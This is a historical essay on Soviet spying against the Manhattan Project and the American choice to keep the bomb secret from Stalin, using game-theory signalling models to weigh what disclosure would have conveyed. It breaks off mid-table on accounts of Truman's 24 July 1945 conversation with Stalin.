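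Stimson and Groves discussed the matter with Roosevelt on 30 December 1944, and Stimson raised it again the next day. He wrote in his diary that he had told the president the Russians were spying on the work but "had not yet gotten any real knowledge of it". He worried about the possible effect of keeping it from them, and he did not expect to keep the secret permanently. Even so, he thought it essential to wait until the Americans were sure of "a real quid pro quo from our frankness". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. They did not discuss what to ask for in return. Groves noted after the first meeting that "no one present was interested in bringing Russia into the picture", at least for the time being.

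Stimson was wrong about how much Moscow had, since Fuchs and Hall had both delivered papers by then. He was closer to the truth about the weapon itself, because the notes on implosion did not arrive until seven weeks after this conversation. But he was planning to bargain with knowledge that the Soviets were already getting from their spies.

No direct evidence shows why two men who knew about the spying still refused to tell Moscow that the project existed. Bernstein suggests they feared that an official disclosure would bring official questions, and then demands to take part that they were not ready to handle. While the project stayed secret, the Soviets could not raise it without admitting that they had spied. Kimball similarly suggests that if Roosevelt had told Stalin about the bomb and then refused to share it, he might have started an open quarrel and would not have calmed Stalin's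 suspicions. Kimball adds that Roosevelt may have been reluctant to boast about an untested weapon.

Kimball and Bernstein disagree about how much thought Roosevelt gave the bomb. Kimball cites Conant, who believed that the president had "only fleeting interest in the atom", and thinks Roosevelt was putting off a decision he did not yet have to make. Bernstein thinks that by late 1942 Roosevelt saw the bomb as very useful, perhaps even dominant, in shaping the postwar world, and was keeping it in reserve to win concessions from Stalin. The agreements Roosevelt signed in 1943 and 1944 favour Bernstein's view, since they all kept the Soviets out, but they don't show what he meant to do with the bomb afterwards. Bernstein himself calls it speculative that Roosevelt would have used the bomb to press Stalin.

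In his last weeks Roosevelt may have been reconsidering whether to keep the bomb secret from the Soviets. On 9 March 1945 he told Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, that the time had come to let them know how far the work had gone, and he implied that Churchill was blocking it. Six days later he acknowledged to Stimson that he would have to choose between continued secrecy and international control with shared information. Yet he had met Stalin at Yalta only a month earlier and had not mentioned the bomb. He died on 12 April without choosing.

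### What Truman inherited

Truman had known almost nothing about the bomb as vice-president. Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, in a meeting of no more than 45 minutes. Groves's 23-page paper covered, among other things, the project's security measures and Russian interest in nuclear fission. Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much unfamiliar information in that time. In his own three-page paper, Stimson warned Truman that the United States would almost certainly not keep its monopoly indefinitely.

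Bernstein argues that Truman did not want to reverse Roosevelt's policy and could hardly have done so anyway. He was succeeding a president whom he and much of the country revered, and he relied on that president's advisers, none of whom urged him to bring the Soviets in during the war. He also had to consider the political damage at home if Americans later learned that he had shared a weapon that cost them $2 billion. James Byrnes, soon to be his Secretary of State, raised his hopes for the monopoly by telling him that the bomb might let the Americans dictate their own terms at the end of the war.

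One of these advisers did change his mind. On 11 September 1945 Stimson signed a memorandum urging Truman to approach the Russians without delay. In the covering letter, reprinted on atomicarchive.com as *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he argued against waiting for the Soviet state to change its attitude to the individual. He thought that a closer relationship over the bomb would speed up that change. Stimson had known about the spying for at least two years by then, and it had not stopped him from making either this recommendation or his 1944 recommendation of silence.

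### How long would the monopoly last?

Waiting for Stalin to offer good terms made sense only if the atomic monopoly would last. Groves encouraged American leaders to think it would, but his estimates of how long changed considerably.

| Forecaster | Date | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| G. M. Read, of the chemical company DuPont | May 1945 | In 4 to 5 years |
| Groves, privately | May 1945 | In 20 years or more |
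| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace, sooner with a major effort |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years if the work was secret, "more likely the latter" |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In perhaps 6 years |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | In perhaps 2 years |
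| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In 5 years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably by mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviets first tested a bomb in August 1949, so the man from DuPont made the closest estimate. His company had built the Americans' plutonium factory. He gave Groves his estimate by telephone, adding that the French would take "damn near eternity". Around the same time, Groves gave Byrnes his own estimate of twenty years.

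Gordin, who collected most of the other forecasts, found that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Groves knew that his organisation had bought up nearly all the uranium anyone had found, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The physicists knew much less about uranium supplies, but they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them perfectly capable of making a bomb. (Oppenheimer was an exception. In 1948 he wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and he had to admit in 1954 that it had been a bad guess.)

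None of these forecasters openly allowed for espionage, and most could not have, because the government kept what it knew about the spying secret. Groves was in a position to know about it. His security chief, John Lansdale, ran a semi-clandestine counterintelligence group that reported directly to Groves, according to a history of American counterintelligence published by the Federation of American Scientists. Yet Gordin concludes that Groves seems not to have considered the spying at all when he made his estimates.

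Leaving out espionage probably accounts for only a year or two of the forecasting error, which reached some sixteen years at the upper end. It matters more for the physicists' forecast. Bethe and Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, and subtracting a year or two for espionage makes their estimate almost exactly right. That is partly luck, because they also knew little about the uranium shortage.

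Better intelligence from inside the Soviet Union might have corrected the forecasts, but the United States had no agents there. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises another explanation, by the historian Vince Houghton. Groves had run a successful, highly centralised intelligence effort against the German bomb project, and Houghton thinks the effort against the Soviet Union failed because it was not similarly centralised. Forecasters also repeated old estimates out of habit, and many who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. In November 1947 Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Ten months later, the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. It had some reason to ignore him, because the Soviets gained from making the Americans think the Soviet Union already had one.

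### Gouzenko and Bentley

On the night of 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left his office with more than a hundred secret documents stuffed in his shirt. He gave them to the Canadian police and asked for asylum. The documents exposed Soviet agents in Canada, Britain and the United States, including Alan Nunn May. On 12 September J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, sent Truman an urgent message reporting Gouzenko's claim that Stalin had made complete information on the atomic bomb "the Number One Project of Soviet espionage".

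News of the spying reached the White House the day after Stimson signed his memorandum. Truman therefore had to consider approaching the Soviets just as he was learning that they were stealing atomic secrets through their embassy in a friendly country.

Gouzenko's papers did not lead investigators to Fuchs or Hall, whom the KGB was running by then. Moscow heard about the defection almost at once from Kim Philby, a Soviet agent high in British intelligence, and Beria later ordered his stations abroad to tighten security. In November an American courier, Elizabeth Bentley, went to the FBI's New York office and named dozens of Soviet sources she had known over seven years.

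All of this stayed secret at first because Mackenzie King feared that a scandal would damage relations with the Soviet Union and upset the coming talks on atomic energy. The American, Canadian and British governments knew that the Soviets had been running an atomic spy ring for about three months before the public did.

### Who told the newspapers?

The first stories appeared in New York on 3 December 1945, when the *Journal-American*, a conservative paper owned by William Randolph Hearst, began a four-part series by Howard Rushmore, a former Communist. Rushmore described a Soviet agent he called "Alfred Adamson", who was clearly Arthur Adams, and asked why nobody had arrested him. According to CrimeReads, the information came from the FBI through Rushmore's boss, a former agent, and Hoover wanted to shame Truman into taking a harder line.

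Early in February 1946 the columnist Drew Pearson revealed that a spy ring connected with the Soviet embassy in Ottawa had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and he raised the possibility of similar spying in the United States. By 16 February the *Journal-American* was reporting that Canada was questioning 22 people. *The New York Times* ran its first story about Gouzenko on 5 March, after the Canadian government had published an official report. Later that month the police arrested Fred Rose, a member of the Canadian parliament who had run an intelligence group in Montreal.

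Nobody has proved who told Pearson. Craig and Radchenko suspect Hoover, who opposed international control and, they think, wanted to stop it. At the time, a committee led by David Lilienthal and Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson was drafting a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The circumstantial evidence against Hoover is quite good, since he had known about Gouzenko since September and seems to have used a friendly newspaper in the same way two months earlier. According to FoxTale Book Shoppe's summary of Amy Knight's *How the Cold War Began*, FBI and Canadian police files show that the bureau used the affair against the Truman administration.

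But Hoover's use of the scandal doesn't prove that he started it. Officials in three countries knew the story by February, and some of them may have had their own reasons to talk. Bischof finds the suspicion of Hoover plausible, but Carew, a retired Defense Department official who reviewed the book for the journal *American Diplomacy*, complains that Craig and Radchenko too often substitute speculation for documented fact. He has a point about the leak, since the evidence shows only that Hoover was probably the source.

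### What the public already thought

Opinion polls in September 1945 found that about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, and that about 90 per cent doubted the United States could keep it.

These answers are compatible, since someone who expects a secret to get out may still want to keep it for as long as possible. Stimson had given Roosevelt much the same advice nine months earlier. Bohr and Bush had hoped that people would favour openness once they saw that the monopoly was temporary. Most Americans seem to have understood this within weeks of Hiroshima but still opposed sharing the secret.

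Publicity about spies cannot have created this opposition, because in September the public knew nothing about Gouzenko and the *Journal-American* series was more than two months away. The publicity could still have hardened the opposition and given politicians a simple way to explain it. By March 1946, a senator who had argued in 1945 that sharing was too risky could point to arrests.

The scandal did not convince everyone that the secret was gone. In December 1945, Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, thought the Soviets could have the bomb in perhaps two years. In April 1946, two months after Pearson's story, he wrote that the secret would probably last no more than five years, so the scandal had not shortened his estimate.

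Congress meanwhile passed the McMahon Act, the 1946 law on atomic energy, which stopped the United States from sharing its research even with Britain. The spy scare cannot have helped the British, since one of the exposed agents was a British physicist. According to Kimball, secrecy at home also contributed. Truman had followed Roosevelt in concealing the extent of the partnership, and Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, so its members voted to end an arrangement they did not know about.

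### Craig and Radchenko's thesis

In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Craig and Radchenko argue that espionage served as an informal channel between two governments that were not discussing the bomb. Moscow could follow the American project through its spies, and Washington knew that Moscow was learning something about it. Craig and Radchenko also argue that publicity about the spying made cooperation with Stalin politically ruinous for Truman.

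It is useful to think of the spying as a channel between the two governments, but it was a poor one. Nearly all the information went to Moscow. The Americans learned that the Soviets were interested, but very little about how far the Soviet project had come. They were also wrong about how much the Soviets had learned, as Stimson's remark at the end of 1944 shows. Neither government could use the spies to ask the other a question and get an answer, as Bohr had hoped they would do in talks.

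Bischof adds that Anglo-American secrecy "invited" the Soviets to spy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Moscow began looking for foreign work on the bomb in 1940, before there was an American project to hide. Disclosure might have removed one of Moscow's excuses for spying but would hardly have stopped the spying while the engineering details stayed secret.

The claim about Truman's politics has better support. Hoover told him privately about Gouzenko in September 1945, but he kept advocating international control through the autumn. Then the story became public, and in March 1946 he appointed Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street financier with no knowledge of atomic energy, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch added terms that Moscow immediately rejected. Craig and Radchenko conclude that Truman, facing an angry public, chose Baruch to sink the plan without disowning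 it.

Baruch's appointment could also suggest that Truman wanted the plan to succeed. Carew mentions that Robert Donovan, a Truman biographer, thought the president chose Baruch to influence public opinion and win over senior Republican senators. Truman would have had less need for their support if he had wanted the plan to fail. Both readings assume that he was worried about opinion at home, and they differ mainly on whether he was trying to satisfy the public or using it as an excuse.

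Historians also differ about what Truman wanted. As Bischof describes their account, Craig and Radchenko think he was cool towards the scientists' idealism and little interested in abstract questions such as international control. Bernstein, too, thinks that public and congressional opinion only helped to deter Truman from a step he did not want to take. But Wellerstein argues that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the century, and that domestic and international politics held him back. The spy scandal matters most if Wellerstein is right, because it would then have blocked something Truman wanted, whereas on Bernstein's view it mostly gave him a reason to do what he would have done anyway.

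In her review of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, which has the same title as the book, Skorobogatov says that any account with a single cause will invite criticism, but she finds this one compelling. Her main objection is that Craig and Radchenko dismiss the influence of scientists on policy after 1944, and she cites the meeting of Soviet and American scientists in Geneva in 1955. A 1955 conference is weak evidence about 1946. But scientists did shape the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and Oppenheimer was its chief technical author, so the dismissal does seem too strong.

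A more serious difficulty is that relations were getting worse for other reasons at the same time, and nobody can separate their effect on American opinion from that of the spy scandal. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, Molotov pressed Soviet demands regardless of the bomb. Stalin was tightening his hold on Eastern Europe, and he gave his speech about preparing for "all contingencies" within days of Pearson's story. Churchill spoke of an iron curtain at Fulton, Missouri, on the day that *The New York Times* first reported on Gouzenko.

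Moscow would have been an obstacle even without a scandal. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), another review of the book, accepts that the publicity about spying was a key factor, but adds that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Craig and Radchenko agree that espionage was not the deepest cause. They think the bomb itself was, because neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat.

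Truman was right about the political danger, at least. In the summer of 1948, Bentley and the former agent Whittaker Chambers testified before Congress. According to the preface to the CIA's *Venona* (1996), Republicans cited their testimony as proof that Roosevelt and Truman had been soft on Communism. By then Truman's government had shared no atomic secrets with the Soviets, the talks on international control had failed, and Fuchs was still passing papers to Moscow from Harwell.

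## What does an offer of disclosure signal to a rival who already knows?

If Roosevelt had told Stalin about the atomic bomb in the autumn of 1944, Stalin would have learned little about it that Soviet intelligence had not already reported. But he would have learned that Roosevelt was willing to tell him, and the two governments could then have discussed the bomb without pretending that it did not exist. The silence arguably did damage of its own, because Stalin knew about the bomb and could see that his allies were hiding it.

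Which of these arguments is right depends more on what each government thought the other knew than on what Stalin knew. Political scientists and economists have worked out much of the reasoning, though usually for other cases, such as arms control and price competition.

### What makes an offer believable

A signal is an action from which another party infers one's intentions. Stalin's spies had told him little about American intentions, and words alone would not have told him much more, since a government that planned to use the bomb for blackmail would also say that it wanted to cooperate. He would have had more reason to believe a signal that a hostile government would lose too much by sending.

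The political scientist Robert Jervis helped develop the idea that states convey their intentions through signals. His classic 1978 article examined the security dilemma, in which states that mean no harm arm themselves for safety, frighten their neighbours into doing the same, and end up in a contest neither wanted. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their own hands by making a commitment that voters would punish them for breaking.

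A private word to Stalin would have been mainly a sunk-cost signal. Roosevelt would have permanently given up some surprise and perhaps some months of the American lead, but American voters would not have known about it and so could not have held him to anything.

To reassure a rival, a signal must also be harder for a hostile government to send than for a friendly one. Andrew Kydd built a theory on this difference in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), concluding that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

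Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with simple payoffs and tested it in a laboratory. Each player is either benign or hostile and does not know which the other is. Both kinds lose the same amount if exploited, but only a hostile player prefers exploiting a cooperative partner to cooperating with it.

| Outcome for a player | Benign player | Hostile player |
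|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a benign player thinks there is a probability t that the other player is also benign, and expects benign players to cooperate and hostile ones to defect. Cooperating is then worth 2t − (1 − t) on average and defecting is worth t, so the player cooperates only if t is above one half. Two benign players who each give the other a 30 per cent chance of being benign will therefore both defect, and they will compete although neither wants to.

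Kydd's solution is to play two rounds and choose the right stakes for the first. If they are too small, a hostile player will cooperate at first in order to cheat when more is at stake. If they are too large, a benign player will not dare to cooperate. With the payoffs above and trust at 30 per cent, the first round works as a test if it is worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. For any level of trust t below one half, the limits are 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). There is always a gap between them, so even very suspicious players can begin with a small enough step. Bohr's plan to start with a slight disclosure and move on to inspection later has the same structure.

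Some scholars doubt that real states can find such a step. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, call this a "Goldilocks problem". They argue that signals nearly always either are too risky for a benign state to send or carry so little risk that a hostile state would send them too. In the experiment, Yoder and Haynes found that benign players recognised one another best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made reassurance considerably harder, contrary to the model. Stalin was probably more suspicious of other people's intentions than the average laboratory subject, so an offer may well have done less to reassure him than the model would predict.

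Espionage makes the Goldilocks problem worse. A hostile government that reveals a secret weapon normally loses the chance to surprise its rival. If it knows the rival has already found out, it loses almost nothing by revealing the weapon and can do so just to look friendly.

### An illustration with numbers

Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Nobody knows what odds Stalin gave on American intentions, or whether he thought in odds.

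Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington is cooperative and a 70 per cent chance that it is hostile. Suppose also that a cooperative government would disclose the project 90 per cent of the time, while a hostile one that thought its secret safe would do so only 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 cases, Washington would be cooperative in 30 and offer disclosure in 27 of them, and it would be hostile in 70 and offer disclosure in 7 of them. An offer would therefore raise Moscow's estimate of the chance that Washington is cooperative from 30 per cent to 79 per cent (27 out of 34). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability given new evidence.

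If the hostile government knows it has lost the secret, it might make the offer 60 per cent of the time in order to seem friendly. It would then account for 42 offers instead of 7, and the chance that an offer comes from a cooperative government would fall from 79 per cent to 39 per cent (27 out of 69). In Kydd's game, a benign player cooperates at 79 per cent and defects at 39.

Moscow already knows everything in the offer, but it can still learn from the offer being made if a hostile government would be less likely to make it than a cooperative one. If both were equally likely to make it, Moscow's estimate would stay at 30 per cent. So showing that Stalin already knew what would be disclosed is not enough to show that disclosure would have been useless. One would also have to show that a hostile Washington would have offered it just as readily.

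With the same numbers, if hostile governments think the secret is safe, 3 cooperative governments and 63 hostile ones stay silent. A Soviet leader who knows about the bomb would put the chance that Washington is cooperative at 3 out of 66, or about 5 per cent. One who has never heard of the bomb does not notice the silence, so his estimate stays at 30 per cent. Keeping the secret therefore does not reduce Soviet trust in Washington until Soviet leaders find out about the bomb.

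These figures assume that a cooperative government nearly always discloses. During a war, it might well keep its most important weapon secret for fear of leaks to the enemy. If it discloses only 30 per cent of the time, 21 cooperative governments stay silent alongside the 63 hostile ones, and silence lowers the estimate only to 25 per cent.

| Assumption | Cooperative government offers | Hostile government offers | Moscow's estimate after an offer | Informed Moscow's estimate after silence |
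|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington thinks the secret safe | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Washington knows the secret is lost | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Wartime caution, secret thought safe | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |
| Wartime caution, secret known to be lost | 30% | 60% | 18% | 43% |

In the last row, oddly, an offer makes Moscow more suspicious and silence makes it less so, because the cautious, cooperative government goes on keeping quiet while the hostile one makes the offer 60 per cent of the time. The cooperative government's silence is probably unrealistic, since it too would have less reason for caution once it had lost the secret. If it also made the offer 60 per cent of the time, Moscow would learn nothing from either an offer or silence.

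But the risk in the row is real for a government that waits until its rival has caught it hiding something, because its sudden frankness may look like a trick.

### What Moscow thought Washington knew

The calculation assumes that Moscow knew whether Washington had discovered the theft, but Moscow would have had to guess. If it thought there was an even chance that Washington knew, it would expect a hostile government to make the offer 35 per cent of the time, halfway between the 10 per cent expected if Washington didn't know and the 60 per cent expected if it did. An offer would then raise Moscow's estimate of the chance that Washington was trustworthy to 52 per cent, just enough for cooperation in Kydd's game. If Moscow thought it more than about 57 per cent likely that Washington knew, the same offer would not be enough.

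So Washington could sincerely offer what it believed was a real secret, and Moscow could dismiss the offer as an empty gesture. Moscow could also make the opposite mistake, placing a high value on a worthless offer from a hostile Washington that knew about the spying, because it thought its spies were still undiscovered.

In late 1944 Stimson believed that the Soviets had no real knowledge of the work, so an offer at that point would have felt like a real concession to the Americans making it. Moscow had no strong reason to doubt this. Gouzenko's defection in September 1945 then showed Soviet leaders that Western governments knew about at least some of the spying. After that, Moscow could more easily interpret an offer as an attempt to make the best of a loss. Bohr worried about another effect of delay, that it would make an approach look like coercion.

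Washington could still have signalled a willingness to give something up by offering information that the spies had not supplied. The planned rate of bomb production and Roosevelt's ideas about the post-war world were both worth knowing and hard to steal. Bohr's proposal included neither at first, because he wanted to begin by asking about attitudes.

### Confirmation from the president

Soviet leaders had intelligence reports about the bomb but could not be sure they were true. For a time, Beria suspected that the British had planted them. Anyone who relies on a spy has to wonder whether the other side is supplying false information.

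Two papers by the same three economists bear on this problem, although they are about spying between companies. They study two firms that sell competing products. Each firm knows its own costs, and one has a spy who reports the other's price before the spying firm sets its own. In the second paper, *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information*, Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2019) consider a spy who may secretly work for the firm he is supposed to be spying on, or pass on false figures from that firm. The spying firm must judge from each report how likely the spy is to be honest, and the economists find no equilibrium in which the reports reveal everything.

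An official statement from Roosevelt about the project would have let Stalin check his spies' reports. If the statement agreed with the stolen papers, Stalin could have been more confident that the papers were genuine. He could also have judged Roosevelt's honesty by comparing the statement with the papers, whereas an uninformed leader would have had to take Roosevelt's word.

Soviet spying could have made American disclosure more persuasive, but only if Roosevelt was accurate, because Stalin would have noticed a misleading account or an obvious omission. Stalin might also have suspected that the American government had planted the documents his spies had obtained and then had Roosevelt repeat what was in them. That would have been an elaborate deception, and Soviet scientists gave him some protection from it by testing the stolen data against their own calculations.

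### Making the knowledge common

Two governments can both know about something without being able to talk about it. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) defines common belief in the same way. In 1944 the American and Soviet governments both knew that the bomb project existed, and the Americans knew that Soviet agents were after it. But neither government could be sure how much the other had learned about what it knew, and neither had acknowledged anything.

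Stalin therefore could not complain about being kept out of the bomb project, or propose terms for controlling the bomb, without giving away his spies. A single sentence about the bomb from Roosevelt would have removed this obstacle, even if Stalin already knew everything in it.

Common knowledge also matters because two friendly governments can fail to cooperate if each expects the other to compete. Yoder and Haynes mention that Kydd's game always has an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds, however benign the players are. They set it aside because they think players who trust each other enough would not settle on it, and they add that cooperating in the first round also helps players coordinate later. An open offer might help them coordinate in a way that private knowledge of the other side's weapons does not, because each side could see that the other had seen the offer.

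Supporters of this argument tend to leave out a drawback. Kimball worried that disclosure followed by a refusal to share would start an open quarrel, which is reasonable because the refusal would also have become common knowledge. A government that wants to disclose a secret but has not decided what to offer next may be better off waiting until it has, although waiting has its own disadvantages if the rival already knows.

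### Why an informed rival may pretend

A rival who already knows the secret may not want the other side to learn that he knows it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a player who secretly knows his opponent's choices and gains each time he acts on what he knows. The opponent sees only how often he guesses right. If her estimate of his ability rises above a certain level, she ends the game for good.

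Suppose she will tolerate an estimate of up to one third. Once her suspicion is close to that limit, the informed player has to guess wrong twice for every correct guess. By Wang's formula, he will do this forever if he values a gain in the next round at more than about 75 per cent of the same gain now. A less patient player will eventually guess correctly too often and lose his source. As Wang admits, the opponent in this model is rather mechanical, and a real one would probably notice a regular pattern of two misses and a hit.

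Most governments that run spies would count as patient by this standard, since a good source is worth far more over years than on one occasion. However, Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, found that people often fail to act this way in a two-stage game of hide-and-seek where some players could spy on others. Many of the spying players did not hide what they knew, even though this cost them money on average and they predicted their opponents' suspicions fairly well.

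For the same reason, Washington could not have learned much from Stalin's first reaction to an offer. He might have been surprised and asked many questions if the news was new to him, but if he already knew, he had good reason to act surprised or show no interest. Bohr hoped that Stalin's answer would reveal his intentions. His answers in later talks, when he had to accept or refuse particular terms, would have been better evidence of them than his first reaction.

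### Silence as a message

The argument that silence did harm resembles a well-known result in economics. As Jin, Luca and Martin explain, companies should reveal everything about the quality of their products if customers can verify the information and revealing it is cheap. The company with the best product will say so. Customers will then assume that the silent companies have something to hide, so the next best will speak up, and so on down to the worst. In practice, customers are often less suspicious of silence than this reasoning requires, and some companies get away with saying nothing.

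The result depends on customers knowing that there is something to reveal. Everyone knows that a restaurant could publish the calories in its food, but very few people outside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb, so most foreign governments could infer nothing from American silence. Because of its spies, Moscow could see that the American government had the bomb, met Soviet leaders regularly and chose not to mention it. Washington believed that it was simply not speaking, but its silence was a message to Moscow, whether or not it intended one.

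Trying to shut out spies can also reveal information. Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter's earlier paper, *To spy or not to (fire the) spy* (2016), asks whether a firm that has identified a spy should fire him. A firm with low costs is tempted to, because it does not want its rival to see its low price and respond by cutting prices. But firing the spy would reveal that the firm's costs are low. Among the firms that might fire him, the one with the highest costs would therefore rather keep him, so that the rival can see that its price is not as low as firing him would suggest. Once that firm keeps its spy, the same reasoning applies to the firm with the next highest costs, and in the end no firm gains by firing him.

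Los Alamos had a similar problem, since Moscow had heard from Ruth Greenglass about its precautions against the Russians. Soviet leaders learned more from precautions aimed at one ally than they would have from general secrecy, which would have revealed very little because the project hid its work from nearly everybody.

The harm is easy to overstate, however. The example's estimate of 5 per cent after silence depends on Moscow thinking that a friendly ally would almost certainly have told it. Soviet leaders were used to secrecy themselves and probably did not think so. The estimate of 25 per cent seems closer to their outlook, although the Anglo-Soviet agreement on weapons gave them some reason to expect more openness. That estimate is only slightly below the 30 per cent they started with.

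The silence also lasted for years. If Moscow had treated three missed opportunities to speak as separate pieces of evidence, each as weak as the one in the cautious case, its estimate would have fallen from 30 to about 17 per cent. But the caution that explained silence on one occasion would usually explain it on the next, so the later occasions added less evidence than this calculation implies. Silence would have counted for more once a reason for it had disappeared, as the fear of leaks to Berlin did when Germany surrendered.

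### Can leaks encourage cooperation?

Some theorists have argued that leaks can make rivals behave better. In *Information leakage forces cooperation*, Matsui (1989) analysed a game that two players repeat without end. Before it starts, there is a small chance that one or both will learn the other's entire strategy and be able to revise their own. Matsui concluded that this leakage forces the players to cooperate.

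Halpern and Pass give a simpler example of why this might happen. Two companies each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, r, and being sued brings a large loss, p. If neither can find out what the other is planning, both sue. Now suppose each company believes its decision has a chance e of leaking, and that the other will sue in return if it does. Suing is then a bad idea if p × e is larger than r. With a gain of 1, a loss of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss is 2, so both companies do better by not suing. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

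The mechanism did not work in 1944, because it depends on the players expecting leaks. American leaders thought they had stopped most of the spying, so they had no reason to expect Stalin to learn of the Hyde Park agreement or respond to it. They also could not see Moscow's response, which was to build up a secret project. Soviet leaders had no American agents to worry about, so they had little reason to fear leaks of their own secrets.

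Research on corporate espionage suggests the same. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) models a monopolist that may build extra capacity to keep a competitor out of its market, and a competitor that uses spies to find out whether it has. If both firms know how accurate the spies are, the monopolist gains from being spied on, because the spies carry its warning to the competitor. According to Wang's summary, if only the competitor knows how accurate they are, greater accuracy benefits the competitor. The second case resembles 1944, when Moscow knew roughly how good its sources were and Washington did not.

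These models apply only partly to the bomb because they are mostly about spying on what a rival intends or has already done. Fan and colleagues distinguish this from the theft of technology, which simply harms the side that loses it. Fuchs and Hall supplied mainly technology. The Americans might have gained something if Stalin had been able to see that they did not plan to attack him, but they gained nothing from his knowing the dimensions of a plutonium core.

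### When no signal would have mattered

The argument so far assumes that Stalin's decision about the bomb depended on his opinion of American intentions. In Kydd's game, a hostile player defects in the final round regardless of what it believes about the other side. If Stalin wanted the bomb so he could dominate his neighbours, a convincing American offer would only have shown him that his rival was easy to exploit.

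An offer could have failed even if he was not hostile. Kydd's benign player cooperates at any level of trust above one half because, in the payoffs above, it loses no more by being exploited than it gains by cooperating with a friend instead of cheating him. If the loss were 99 times the gain, a benign player would need to be 99 per cent sure of the other side. Craig and Radchenko's claim that neither government could accept a 1 per cent chance of cheating amounts to saying that the loss would be that large.

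Even the best offer in the example falls far short, raising Moscow's estimate only to 79 per cent. Two further signals of the same strength would raise the estimate above 99 per cent, but only if each gave Moscow independent evidence. Repeated gestures by the same president for the same reasons would not provide it.

An offer of disclosure would also have revealed the intentions only of the government that made it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and whatever Stalin had concluded about him would have been of limited use in judging Truman. If Stalin thought, as Holloway argues, that the American monopoly was the danger, disclosure would not have removed it, because only the Americans would have had the bomb. He could have believed everything Roosevelt told him and still decided to build his own for protection against Roosevelt's successors. In that case, an offer might have improved relations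 on other subjects, but it could not have stopped the Soviet bomb project.

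## What happened when the secret was partly disclosed in 1945?

Nobody made Stalin the offer that Bohr had wanted, but the Soviet government did receive some information openly in 1945. On 24 July Truman told Stalin about a new weapon. On 12 August the American government published a book on how it had made the bomb. In November Bohr answered a Soviet physicist's questions in Copenhagen. None of these disclosures included a proposal for controlling the bomb, and only Truman's came before Hiroshima. They are still the best evidence of how the Soviet government responded to openness.

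### The advice Truman received

Truman did not use all the advice available to him. The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists chaired by Stimson that advised him on the bomb, discussed the Russians on 31 May 1945. Oppenheimer wanted to tell them about the bomb in general terms, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wondered about inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes feared that Stalin would then ask to join the partnership, and the committee dropped the idea.

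On 21 June the committee changed its mind. It now thought that, if a suitable moment came at Potsdam, Truman should tell Stalin that the Americans were working on the weapon and expected to use it against Japan. He should add that he hoped to discuss later how to make it serve peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman should say he was not ready to give them.

Stimson wanted to disclose a little more. According to his diary, he advised Truman on 3 July to tell Stalin that the Americans knew the Russians were also working on the bomb. Neither leader would then have had to pretend that he knew nothing of the other's project.

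According to Churchill's minute of his talk with Truman on 18 July, he suggested linking the news of the bomb to the test, which had taken place two days earlier. Truman would then have an answer if Stalin asked why nobody had told him before.

The test also gave Truman less reason to confide in Stalin. According to OSTI's historians, he now needed Soviet help against Japan much less, and he and his advisers were no longer sure they wanted it, because it would give Moscow a say in Japan's future.

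### Five accounts of a short conversation

No official record of the 24 July conversation has been found. The U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note* on it prints memoir accounts by Truman, Byrnes, Churchill and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. Truman also described it on the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library (1945).

| Account | What Truman told Stalin | How Stalin responded |
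|---|---|---|
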